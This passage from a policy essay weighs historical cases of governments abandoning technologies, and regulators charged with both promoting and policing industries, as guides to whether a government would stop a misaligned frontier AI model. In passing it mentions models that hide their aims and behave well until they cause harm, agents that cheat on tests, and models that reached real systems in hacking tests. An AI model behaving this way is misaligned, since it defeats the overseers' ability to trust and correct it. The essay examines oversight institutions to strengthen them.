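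Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological weapons, doubts the official reasons. In *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), he points out that large trials had shown the weapons to be fairly predictable. During tests in the Pacific in 1964, a 32-mile-long cloud of bacteria drifted more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. None of the agents in the arsenal spread from person to person, though Nixon had warned of global epidemics. Tucker thinks it plausible that American planners wanted to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap alternative to the atomic bomb, and so gave the misleading impression that biological weapons were not worth having. He adds that Nixon may have hoped to deflect criticism of the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam.

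The October paper weakens part of this account, because it had no foreign audience to mislead and it too called the weapons unreliable. But it was part of a review that began partly because of expected criticism, and it gave great weight to the political disadvantages of each option. The two accounts are also compatible on the main point, since a weapon that can kill a city's population can still add little to the power of a state with thousands of nuclear warheads.

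The United States stopped without knowing what the Soviet Union was doing. The October paper described intelligence on foreign biological weapons as very limited. In terms of the formal models, the American government thought it would lose so little by falling behind that Soviet behaviour hardly mattered.

The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Soviet biologists had persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce much better weapons, and the armed forces wanted them. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, though there is no reliable figure for its total cost. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and many of those who ran the programme assumed the Americans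 were cheating too.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and continued its biological weapons programme. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed what Biopreparat was doing, but Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Ed Regis, whose history of the American programme Tucker was reviewing, calls Nixon's decision naive because of this Soviet deception. Tucker thinks this is too harsh, since many more countries would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. The United States also suffered no known military harm from the Soviet lead, but this was partly because the weapon mattered so little. It therefore offers little reassurance to a government considering whether to let a rival lead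 in AI.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons by itself and then given them up. Its government began work on nuclear explosives in the 1970s, when it faced war on its borders and international isolation over apartheid. By 1989 it had six bombs and was building a seventh. The program cost roughly 700 million rand, according to official accounts.

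South Africa's government intended its six nuclear bombs to draw the United States into a conflict, not to win a war on their own. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, it planned to reveal the weapons to Western governments and, if necessary, test one. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, which removed much of the threat.

F. W. de Klerk became president the following year and soon ordered the weapons dismantled. Armscor, the state company that built them, and some in the armed forces had an interest in continuing, but the programme was so secret that few people could have organised opposition. De Klerk later said he ended it because the military threat had faded and the bombs had become an obstacle to better relations with other countries. Many historians suspect that his government, which was about to negotiate an end to white rule, also did not want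 its successors to inherit the bombs. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and parliament learned about the weapons only in 1993.

No rival could take advantage of the decision. None of South Africa's neighbours had nuclear weapons or was building them, and the Soviet Union was reducing its role in the region.

### German nuclear power

West Germany promoted nuclear power from the 1950s with research money, tax advantages and public guarantees. A study for Greenpeace, which opposed nuclear power, put state support up to 2010 at roughly €200 billion. Other estimates are much lower because they don't count tax advantages as spending.

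*Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, traces German opposition to nuclear power to a local protest in the 1970s against a planned reactor at Wyhl. The protesters' movement helped create the Green Party. Germany did not start building any new reactors after 1982, and a government that included the Greens later agreed to close the existing reactors gradually. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the reactors' lives by an average of about 12 years.

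On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan and caused three meltdowns. Within four days Chancellor Angela Merkel had ordered Germany's oldest reactors offline. That June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close all the country's reactors by the end of 2022. The companies that owned them wanted to keep running them and sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government let the last three reactors run a few months past the deadline, until April 2023.

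Fukushima showed that a rich and technically advanced country could lose control of a nuclear plant, though it revealed nothing new about the design of German reactors. The accident also changed German politics. Merkel's party faced an important state election two weeks later, and the Greens won enough votes to lead the new state government.

Germany gave up something valuable when it closed about half of its nuclear reactors. In a study cited by AI Impacts, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated that the closures raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused $1.8 billion a year in climate damage. They also estimated that air pollution from the replacement power plants killed about 1,100 more people each year. The closures avoided only about $0.2 billion a year in accident risk and waste costs.

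France kept its reactors and still gets about 70% of its electricity from them. After the 1973 oil crisis, its government decided to rely on nuclear power without a parliamentary debate, and protesters had much less success there than in Germany. Because French reactors do not threaten Germany's security and Germany can buy electricity from France, German leaders could treat closing their own reactors as a choice about cost and safety at home.

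### Comparing the six decisions

| Programme | Was a rival continuing? | Had the expected gain shrunk? | Was the danger shown or feared? | Was there a substitute? | Who held the veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American supersonic airliner (stopped) | Yes, Britain, France and the Soviet Union | Yes, because of noise and rising costs | Noise shown, ozone damage feared | Ordinary jets | Congress |
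| American biological weapons (stopped) | Yes, but Washington knew little about it | Yes, according to most agencies | Killing power shown in trials, epidemics feared | Nuclear weapons | The president |
| South African nuclear weapons (stopped) | No | Yes, as the military threat faded | Feared | Diplomacy and conventional forces | The president |
| German nuclear power (stopped) | Yes, France, but it posed no threat | Only slightly | Shown in other countries | Coal, gas, renewables and imports | The governing coalition and parliament |
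| Concorde (continued) | Yes, though the Americans withdrew in 1971 | Yes, sharply | Noise shown, ozone damage feared | Ordinary jets | Both governments, since neither could easily leave alone |
| Soviet biological weapons (continued) | No, but officials suspected it | No, because genetic engineering promised more | Shown by the 1979 leak | Nuclear weapons | A few party and military leaders |

A substitute was available in all six cases, so having one doesn't explain why some governments stopped and others didn't. A shrinking gain doesn't explain it either. Britain and France continued with Concorde after its market had disappeared, and Germany closed reactors that could have run profitably for years.

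Who had the power to stop a programme seems to have mattered more than the reasons for stopping it. American and European officials faced much the same noise and market problems with their supersonic airliners, but the American programme had to survive a vote in Congress every year, while the treaty between Britain and France gave France leverage to keep Britain in the European one. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons and knew that a biological attack would be hard to control. In Washington, several departments had to comment on the army's biological weapons programme, and officials expected Congress and the press to ask about it, while in Moscow the reviewers were largely people who wanted the Soviet programme.

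A public veto does not guarantee restraint, though. South Africa made its decision as secretly as the Soviet Union did, but chose to stop because its leader wanted to.

### Did any state give up a technology it thought decisive?

None of the four cases clearly involved a state giving up a technology it expected to provide a decisive advantage over an enemy. Nixon thought the supersonic airliner was important for American leadership in aviation, but Congress didn't, and nobody expected it to decide a conflict. Most of Nixon's officials saw little military use for biological weapons. When Germany abandoned nuclear power, it gave up cheap electricity rather than an advantage over an enemy.

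South Africa is the closest example. Its leaders had once seen nuclear weapons as a last resort that might save white rule. By the time F. W. de Klerk gave them up, the foreign threat was receding and he was preparing to share power. The weapons might still have worked as intended, but his government no longer had the same use for them.

Such cases are harder to judge because a government that gives up a technology has reason to say it was never much use, which saves it from explaining the sacrifice. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and technology, warns in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that historians can then mistake a real choice for a recognition that the technology would not work. If Tucker is right, American biological weapons are an example. The October 1969 paper is unusually good evidence because officials wrote it before the decision and kept it secret.

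Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that an AI system likely to destroy its makers is worthless to them, so states need only good information, not a treaty, to avoid building one. On this view, a government that stopped a dangerous model would be doing what Nixon's officials did when they concluded that a weapon had little use, rather than giving up a decisive technology.

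Grace's argument works well if officials are nearly certain that a model is misaligned. But a model with a 20% chance of causing disaster and an 80% chance of securing a lead over China would look neither worthless nor safe, and none of the four governments that stopped faced a choice like that. Their decisions therefore support the view that governments will abandon a technology they no longer think is worthwhile, but they are much weaker evidence that a government will give up a probable victory because of a possible catastrophe.

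### Longer lists of restraint

Grace and Maas have collected many more examples to challenge the common belief that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Grace's list is mostly civilian technologies that people slowed for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators stopped human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists paused some early experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed on rules for them. Hardly anyone has tried to clone humans or edit the genes of human embryos for reproduction, and China imprisoned a scientist who did the latter.

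Grace concludes that economic pressure to develop technologies is weaker than people think, and that countries with different cultures often adopt similar limits without negotiating them. She also lists nuclear and biological weapons, but wonders whether states held back only because such weapons "just aren't useful", a doubt that also applies to Nixon's decision.

Maas looks more at strategic technologies. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. In the early 1990s, the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year AI programme to build "machines that think" because of disappointing results rather than danger, and moved the money to more practical computing.

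Maas says his survey has about 160 candidate cases, many needing much more study. Some look doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to customers who found petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries probably mattered more. He also includes Project Westford, an American plan to put a belt of copper needles into orbit for bouncing military radio signals. The needles worked, but communications satellites soon did the job better.

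In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) estimates that cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost, yet scientists and activists have prevented most research on it. But he finds it unclear how tempted anyone was to pursue this civilian technology, because no company or country could collect more than part of the benefits. Frontier AI is more tempting because developers can charge for their models and armies can keep theirs secret.

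A more general objection is that such lists leave out the failures. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody resisted a valuable technology, so its results can't show how often people tried and failed. Such failures are easy to find. In 1899 the main European powers agreed not to use shells that spread poison gas, and in the First World War both sides used gas on a huge scale. In October 1949 a committee of American scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb three months later.

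The hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel to an AI model that would put a state ahead of its rivals than any of the four abandoned programmes, because Truman's advisers expected the bomb to be very important and feared that the Soviet Union would build it first. Expert warnings and moral objections did not stop its development.

Maas thinks the historical record is also biased in the opposite direction. People remember terrible weapons and broken treaties, while proposed technologies that nobody built leave little or no record. Nobody knows which bias is greater. If 160 attempts at restraint succeeded, the success rate was 50% if another 160 failed, but only 9% if 1,600 failed.

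Nuclear weapons are one of the few technologies with a rough rate of abandonment. Maas reports that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 weapons programmes. Nine states have such weapons today, so between 71% and 76% of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. That share includes programmes that governments only considered, and many of the states that ended theirs could rely on American protection instead. The United States and the Soviet Union, which led the nuclear race, kept their weapons.

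The six cases also can't be used to estimate how often governments abandon technologies they have promoted. They come from different countries and involve different kinds of technology, and a different six could suggest the opposite conclusion. Nor are they independent. Kennedy launched the American airliner partly because of Concorde, and the Soviet Union's biologists made their case for new weapons after the Americans had stopped. The cases can show that governments sometimes stop while a rival continues, and suggest what made stopping easier, but they can't show how likely a government is to stop an AI model.

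### What frontier AI has in common with them

Frontier AI has political support similar to what the supersonic airliner had. Companies, unions and politicians defend it as a source of jobs and national leadership and warn that foreigners will build it anyway. Congress could end the airliner by refusing to fund it, but frontier AI depends mostly on private money, so a government would have to ban the work to stop it.

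German nuclear power is closer in that respect, since private companies owned the reactors and much of the economy used the electricity they produced. German politicians also acted in response to an accident in another country, which suggests that a disaster with a foreign model could lead governments to act against their own developers. The closure took 12 years, however. A government could switch off a misaligned model much faster, but the hospitals and companies that used it would have less time to find a replacement. Korzekwa adds that nuclear regulation can succeed even if some dangerous plants remain, because each plant adds only a limited risk, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone.

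Like biological weapons, AI comes from research with many peaceful uses, and others can copy it cheaply once they know how. A government could hide a forbidden training run in a commercial data centre, as the Soviet Union hid weapons work in a network that made vaccines. The United States may also have a reason to discourage cheap AI that could help weaker states, similar to the motive Tucker attributes to Nixon's planners. But Nixon could give up biological weapons because he still had nuclear ones. Officials who believe that AI will decide the next war have no comparable fallback.

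South Africa could prove that it had dismantled its nuclear weapons because international inspectors compared its stock of enriched uranium with the records of the plant that had made it. Inspectors could similarly count AI chips, but they could not confirm that a government had deleted every copy of a model. A pause in training would therefore be easier to verify than the destruction of a finished model.

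Governments that sponsor AI could also repeat Britain's mistake with Concorde by signing international agreements with no exit clause. If deals such as the one for the Abu Dhabi campus don't allow withdrawal for safety reasons, a halt could cause a diplomatic dispute as well as a domestic one.

Maas is cautious about applying his examples to AI. States found it easier to abandon projects that needed many years of work before producing anything useful, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. The first two conditions don't fit AI, because developers sell useful products at every stage and many companies compete. The third fits AI better, because Americans have become much warier of it since Maas wrote in 2022.

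Timing may matter too. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop its spread, because other countries can copy a design once it exists and has shown its value. Congress ended the American airliner program before the plane had carried any passengers, so no one lost a service they already used. A frontier model is likewise easiest to stop during training, but that is also when a government would have the least evidence of what the model might do.

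## Agencies told both to promote and to regulate

To stop a model in training, a government would need an agency that can examine the model and is willing to report bad news. Governments have often given such work to agencies with a dual mandate, which also had to help the industry grow.

Promotion usually gets more attention. A new power station has an opening ceremony, employees and a politician who takes credit for it, whereas nobody can point to the accident that an inspector prevented. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an agency head who ignores the risk for a four-year term has a 96% chance of leaving before it happens, with a good record of quick approvals. The companies that want those approvals also lobby the agency constantly, while the people an accident might hurt don't yet know who they are.

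Agencies also need experts, and most experts work for the industry. An inspector who hopes for a better-paid job there has a reason not to annoy a future employer. A ban on taking such jobs would remove that incentive, but it could leave the agency without anyone who understands the technology.

### Three agencies that governments broke up

A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. In 1965 scientists working for the commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 45,000 people, but the commission kept this estimate from the public until 1973. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency cooling water escaped through a broken pipe instead of reaching the model reactor's core. The commission kept licensing reactors under interim rules, although engineers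 at its laboratories doubted that the cooling systems would work. Larger tests later in the decade were more reassuring, so the commission may have been right about the cooling, but by then it had lost much of the public's trust.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. Many of the same people stayed in their jobs. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC.

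The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected about $13 billion a year from them and inspected their rigs. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. One inspector visited a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it, and reported no violations. The service had considered compulsory safety-management plans since 1991 but left them voluntary after the industry objected. In 2009 it exempted BP's Macondo well from a detailed environmental review. The following April the well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 people, and leaked oil for 87 days. The service made the safety plans compulsory six months after the blowout. By October 2011 the government had replaced it with three bodies, for leasing, revenue and safety, all still within the Interior Department.

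Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Over fifty years, 68 ministry officials took jobs at electricity companies. In 2007 the agency asked a power company to get local people to speak in favour of nuclear power at a public meeting. From 2006 it knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima Daiichi site could cut off all power there, but it did not force the owner, Tepco, to prepare for one. Tepco calculated in 2008 that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, above the 5.7 metres it had planned for, but did not tell the agency until four days before the tsunami of March 2011. A parliamentary inquiry called the nuclear accident that followed man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco. In 2012 Japan created a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority under the environment ministry and restricted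 its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power.

### Why flying became safe anyway

From 1958 to 1996, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty both to promote aviation and to keep it safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on an airline flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 1.3 million in 1988–1997. US airlines were among the safest in both periods.

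The FAA still made a mistake one would expect from a promoter. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario. The head of the FAA agreed by telephone with the manufacturer that a voluntary repair notice would be enough. Two years later the same fault brought down a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris and killed 346 people.

Air crashes were frequent enough for officials to expect blame for one during their careers. If a type of accident happens about once a year, an agency head has a 2% chance of getting through four years without one, compared with 96% for the rare disaster. Engineers also learned from each crash what to fix. The National Transportation Safety Board, which became fully independent of the transport department in 1975, investigates accidents and publishes its findings. It can't order anyone to act, but the FAA has to explain publicly why it rejects a recommendation.

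Self-interest alone doesn't explain aviation's safety record. Airlines do profit from safety, because frightened passengers stay away. After a ValuJet crash killed 110 people in 1996, the airline stopped flying for months and later took the name of a company it bought. But oil and nuclear companies also had plenty to lose from an accident. BP lost more than $60 billion over Deepwater Horizon, and the Japanese state had to take control of Tepco after the Fukushima disaster. Frequent, visible accidents and independent investigators probably mattered more to aviation's record than self-interest did.

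After the ValuJet crash, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation. But the agency still depended on Boeing's expertise, and it let the company's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. China's regulator, which had less interest in Boeing's success, grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did.

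Frontier AI resembles aviation in some ways. Customers notice when a model makes mistakes, and the 2026 hacking tests in which models reached real systems were a kind of near miss. But a misaligned model may behave well until it does serious harm, so its users would get less warning than airline passengers. AI also has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board. After the 2026 incidents, the developers and the UK AI Security Institute largely investigated themselves.

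### The American testing centre

The main American and British testing bodies can't order a developer to do anything, so they aren't regulators and don't, strictly speaking, have a dual mandate. But the American one has a duty to promote AI, and both work for governments that promote it.

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk, he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for regulation and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", though he also said models would remain secure. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence"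 with "super intelligence", and the centre then changed its name again. The Commerce Department says the new term better captures the technology's promise.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's present mandate. The centre is the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and looks for "demonstrable risks" such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. If its testers found a serious fault in an American model, their report could give foreign regulators a good argument for the rules that the centre is supposed to oppose. The focus on "demonstrable" risks also favours dangers that an expert can show in a test, and a model's hidden aims can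 seldom be shown that way. According to a presentation by NIST (2026), the centre has done some relevant work, including research on AI agents that cheat in tests to raise their scores. The presentation lists the spread of AI through the American economy first among the centre's five priorities.

Promoting AI may help the centre fund its testing. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, while NIST's total budget, excluding projects chosen by Congress, would fall by 28%. The request lists innovation, the adoption of American AI abroad and "marketplace dominance" before testing. If the centre had offered only warnings, its budget might have been cut too.

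The centre has had little independence in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started in April, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Transformer also reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, although NIST's website features one of a Chinese model released that month.

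The centre also had little say in the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its staff seem to have tested the model days beforehand, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The order came from the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote economic growth, so a department with that purpose can still restrain a company when the people around the president want it to.

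In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the centre could gain influence and money. Both are possible because testers who work near the president can warn him directly but will find it harder to warn anyone else.

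### The British institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 so that rapid advances in AI would not come as a surprise. Ministers did not want developers "marking their own homework", in the words of the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told Parliament that the new name better reflected the institute's work on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. His department, DSIT, announced the change alongside an agreement to explore how Anthropic's Claude could improve public services. This made the government a potential customer of a company whose models its institute tested.

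Ministers have not given the AI Security Institute legal powers. When an MP asked about such powers in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and left most regulation to existing bodies. Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, also pointed to existing regulators when asked about binding functions that October.

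The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's government broke up DSIT. The Cabinet Office also took on AI strategy and the job of spreading AI through the public sector. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth. In September Jade Leung became both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praising her for building up the institute and for establishing the AI growth zones, where data centres get cheaper power. Such dual roles can bring safety advice to the people planning to promote AI, but they also give the adviser a stake in the promotion's success.

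| | American centre | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Commerce Department, through NIST, with some staff reporting informally to the White House | Cabinet Office |
| Yearly budget | $10 million to $15 million, depending on whether one counts a loan | About eight times the American centre's $10 million |
| Formal duty to promote the industry | Yes | No, though its parent body promotes AI |
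| Power to block a model | None | None |
| Public assessments of models | Stopped by the administration in June 2026 | Continuing |

The British institute also lacks power but has achieved more than the American centre. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several weaknesses found by the institute and none found by the centre. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised the institute another £120 million in October, twice what the same package added to a fund that invests in British AI companies.

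That month, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The institute has more than a hundred technical experts. But the factory inspectors could enter a mill without its owner's consent, while the institute tests unreleased models only if developers let it. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

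### When the whole government is the promoter

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the American centre in law, which would make it harder for a president to abolish. The House Science Committee's draft text (2026) keeps the centre under the commerce secretary. According to Transformer, some members have discussed moving it to the energy, defence or state department because the Commerce Department's duty to encourage growth could conflict with safety. But the Department of Energy offers land and loans for AI infrastructure, and the Defense Department is a major customer, so neither would be neutral.

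Japan's experience suggests that a separate regulator can resist a government that promotes the industry. By 2023 the government again wanted to use as much nuclear power as possible. But in November 2024 the Nuclear Regulation Authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. The authority had the legal power to refuse, and its commissioners had fixed terms. The public also remembered Fukushima, so a minister who overruled the authority would have taken a political risk.

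A president can weaken the separation between promotion and regulation. Congress took promotion away from the nuclear regulator half a century ago, but President Trump restored part of that role in May 2025, when he ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider the economic benefits of nuclear power as well as the dangers. The order also required the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and it mentioned AI among the industries that needed the electricity. The following month he dismissed one of the commissioners.

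Separating promotion from regulation therefore helps most when the regulator has powers and money that the head of government can't easily take away. Few American politicians are proposing such a regulator for AI. One draft law would have the centre license private auditors and require frontier developers to hire them, but Transformer points out that developers could ignore the auditors' recommendations.

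Giving testers a right to publish their findings would be a smaller reform and might still do much good. The National Transportation Safety Board has influenced aviation for decades without being able to ground an aircraft, because passengers, airlines and Congress can read its reports. The voluntary review scheme of June 2026 gives the public no right to read what the American testers find. If the testers reported privately that a model was misaligned, the only people who could act would be its developer and officials who might want to use it.

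Foreign testers can fill part of this gap, as China's aviation regulator did with the 737 MAX. Britain has no leading AI company of its own to protect, so its institute should find it easier to publish an American model's faults. But the institute still needs American developers' goodwill for access, and the British government has other reasons to please them. The October package that gave the institute its £120 million also included a new biosecurity laboratory, for which OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in free use of their models.
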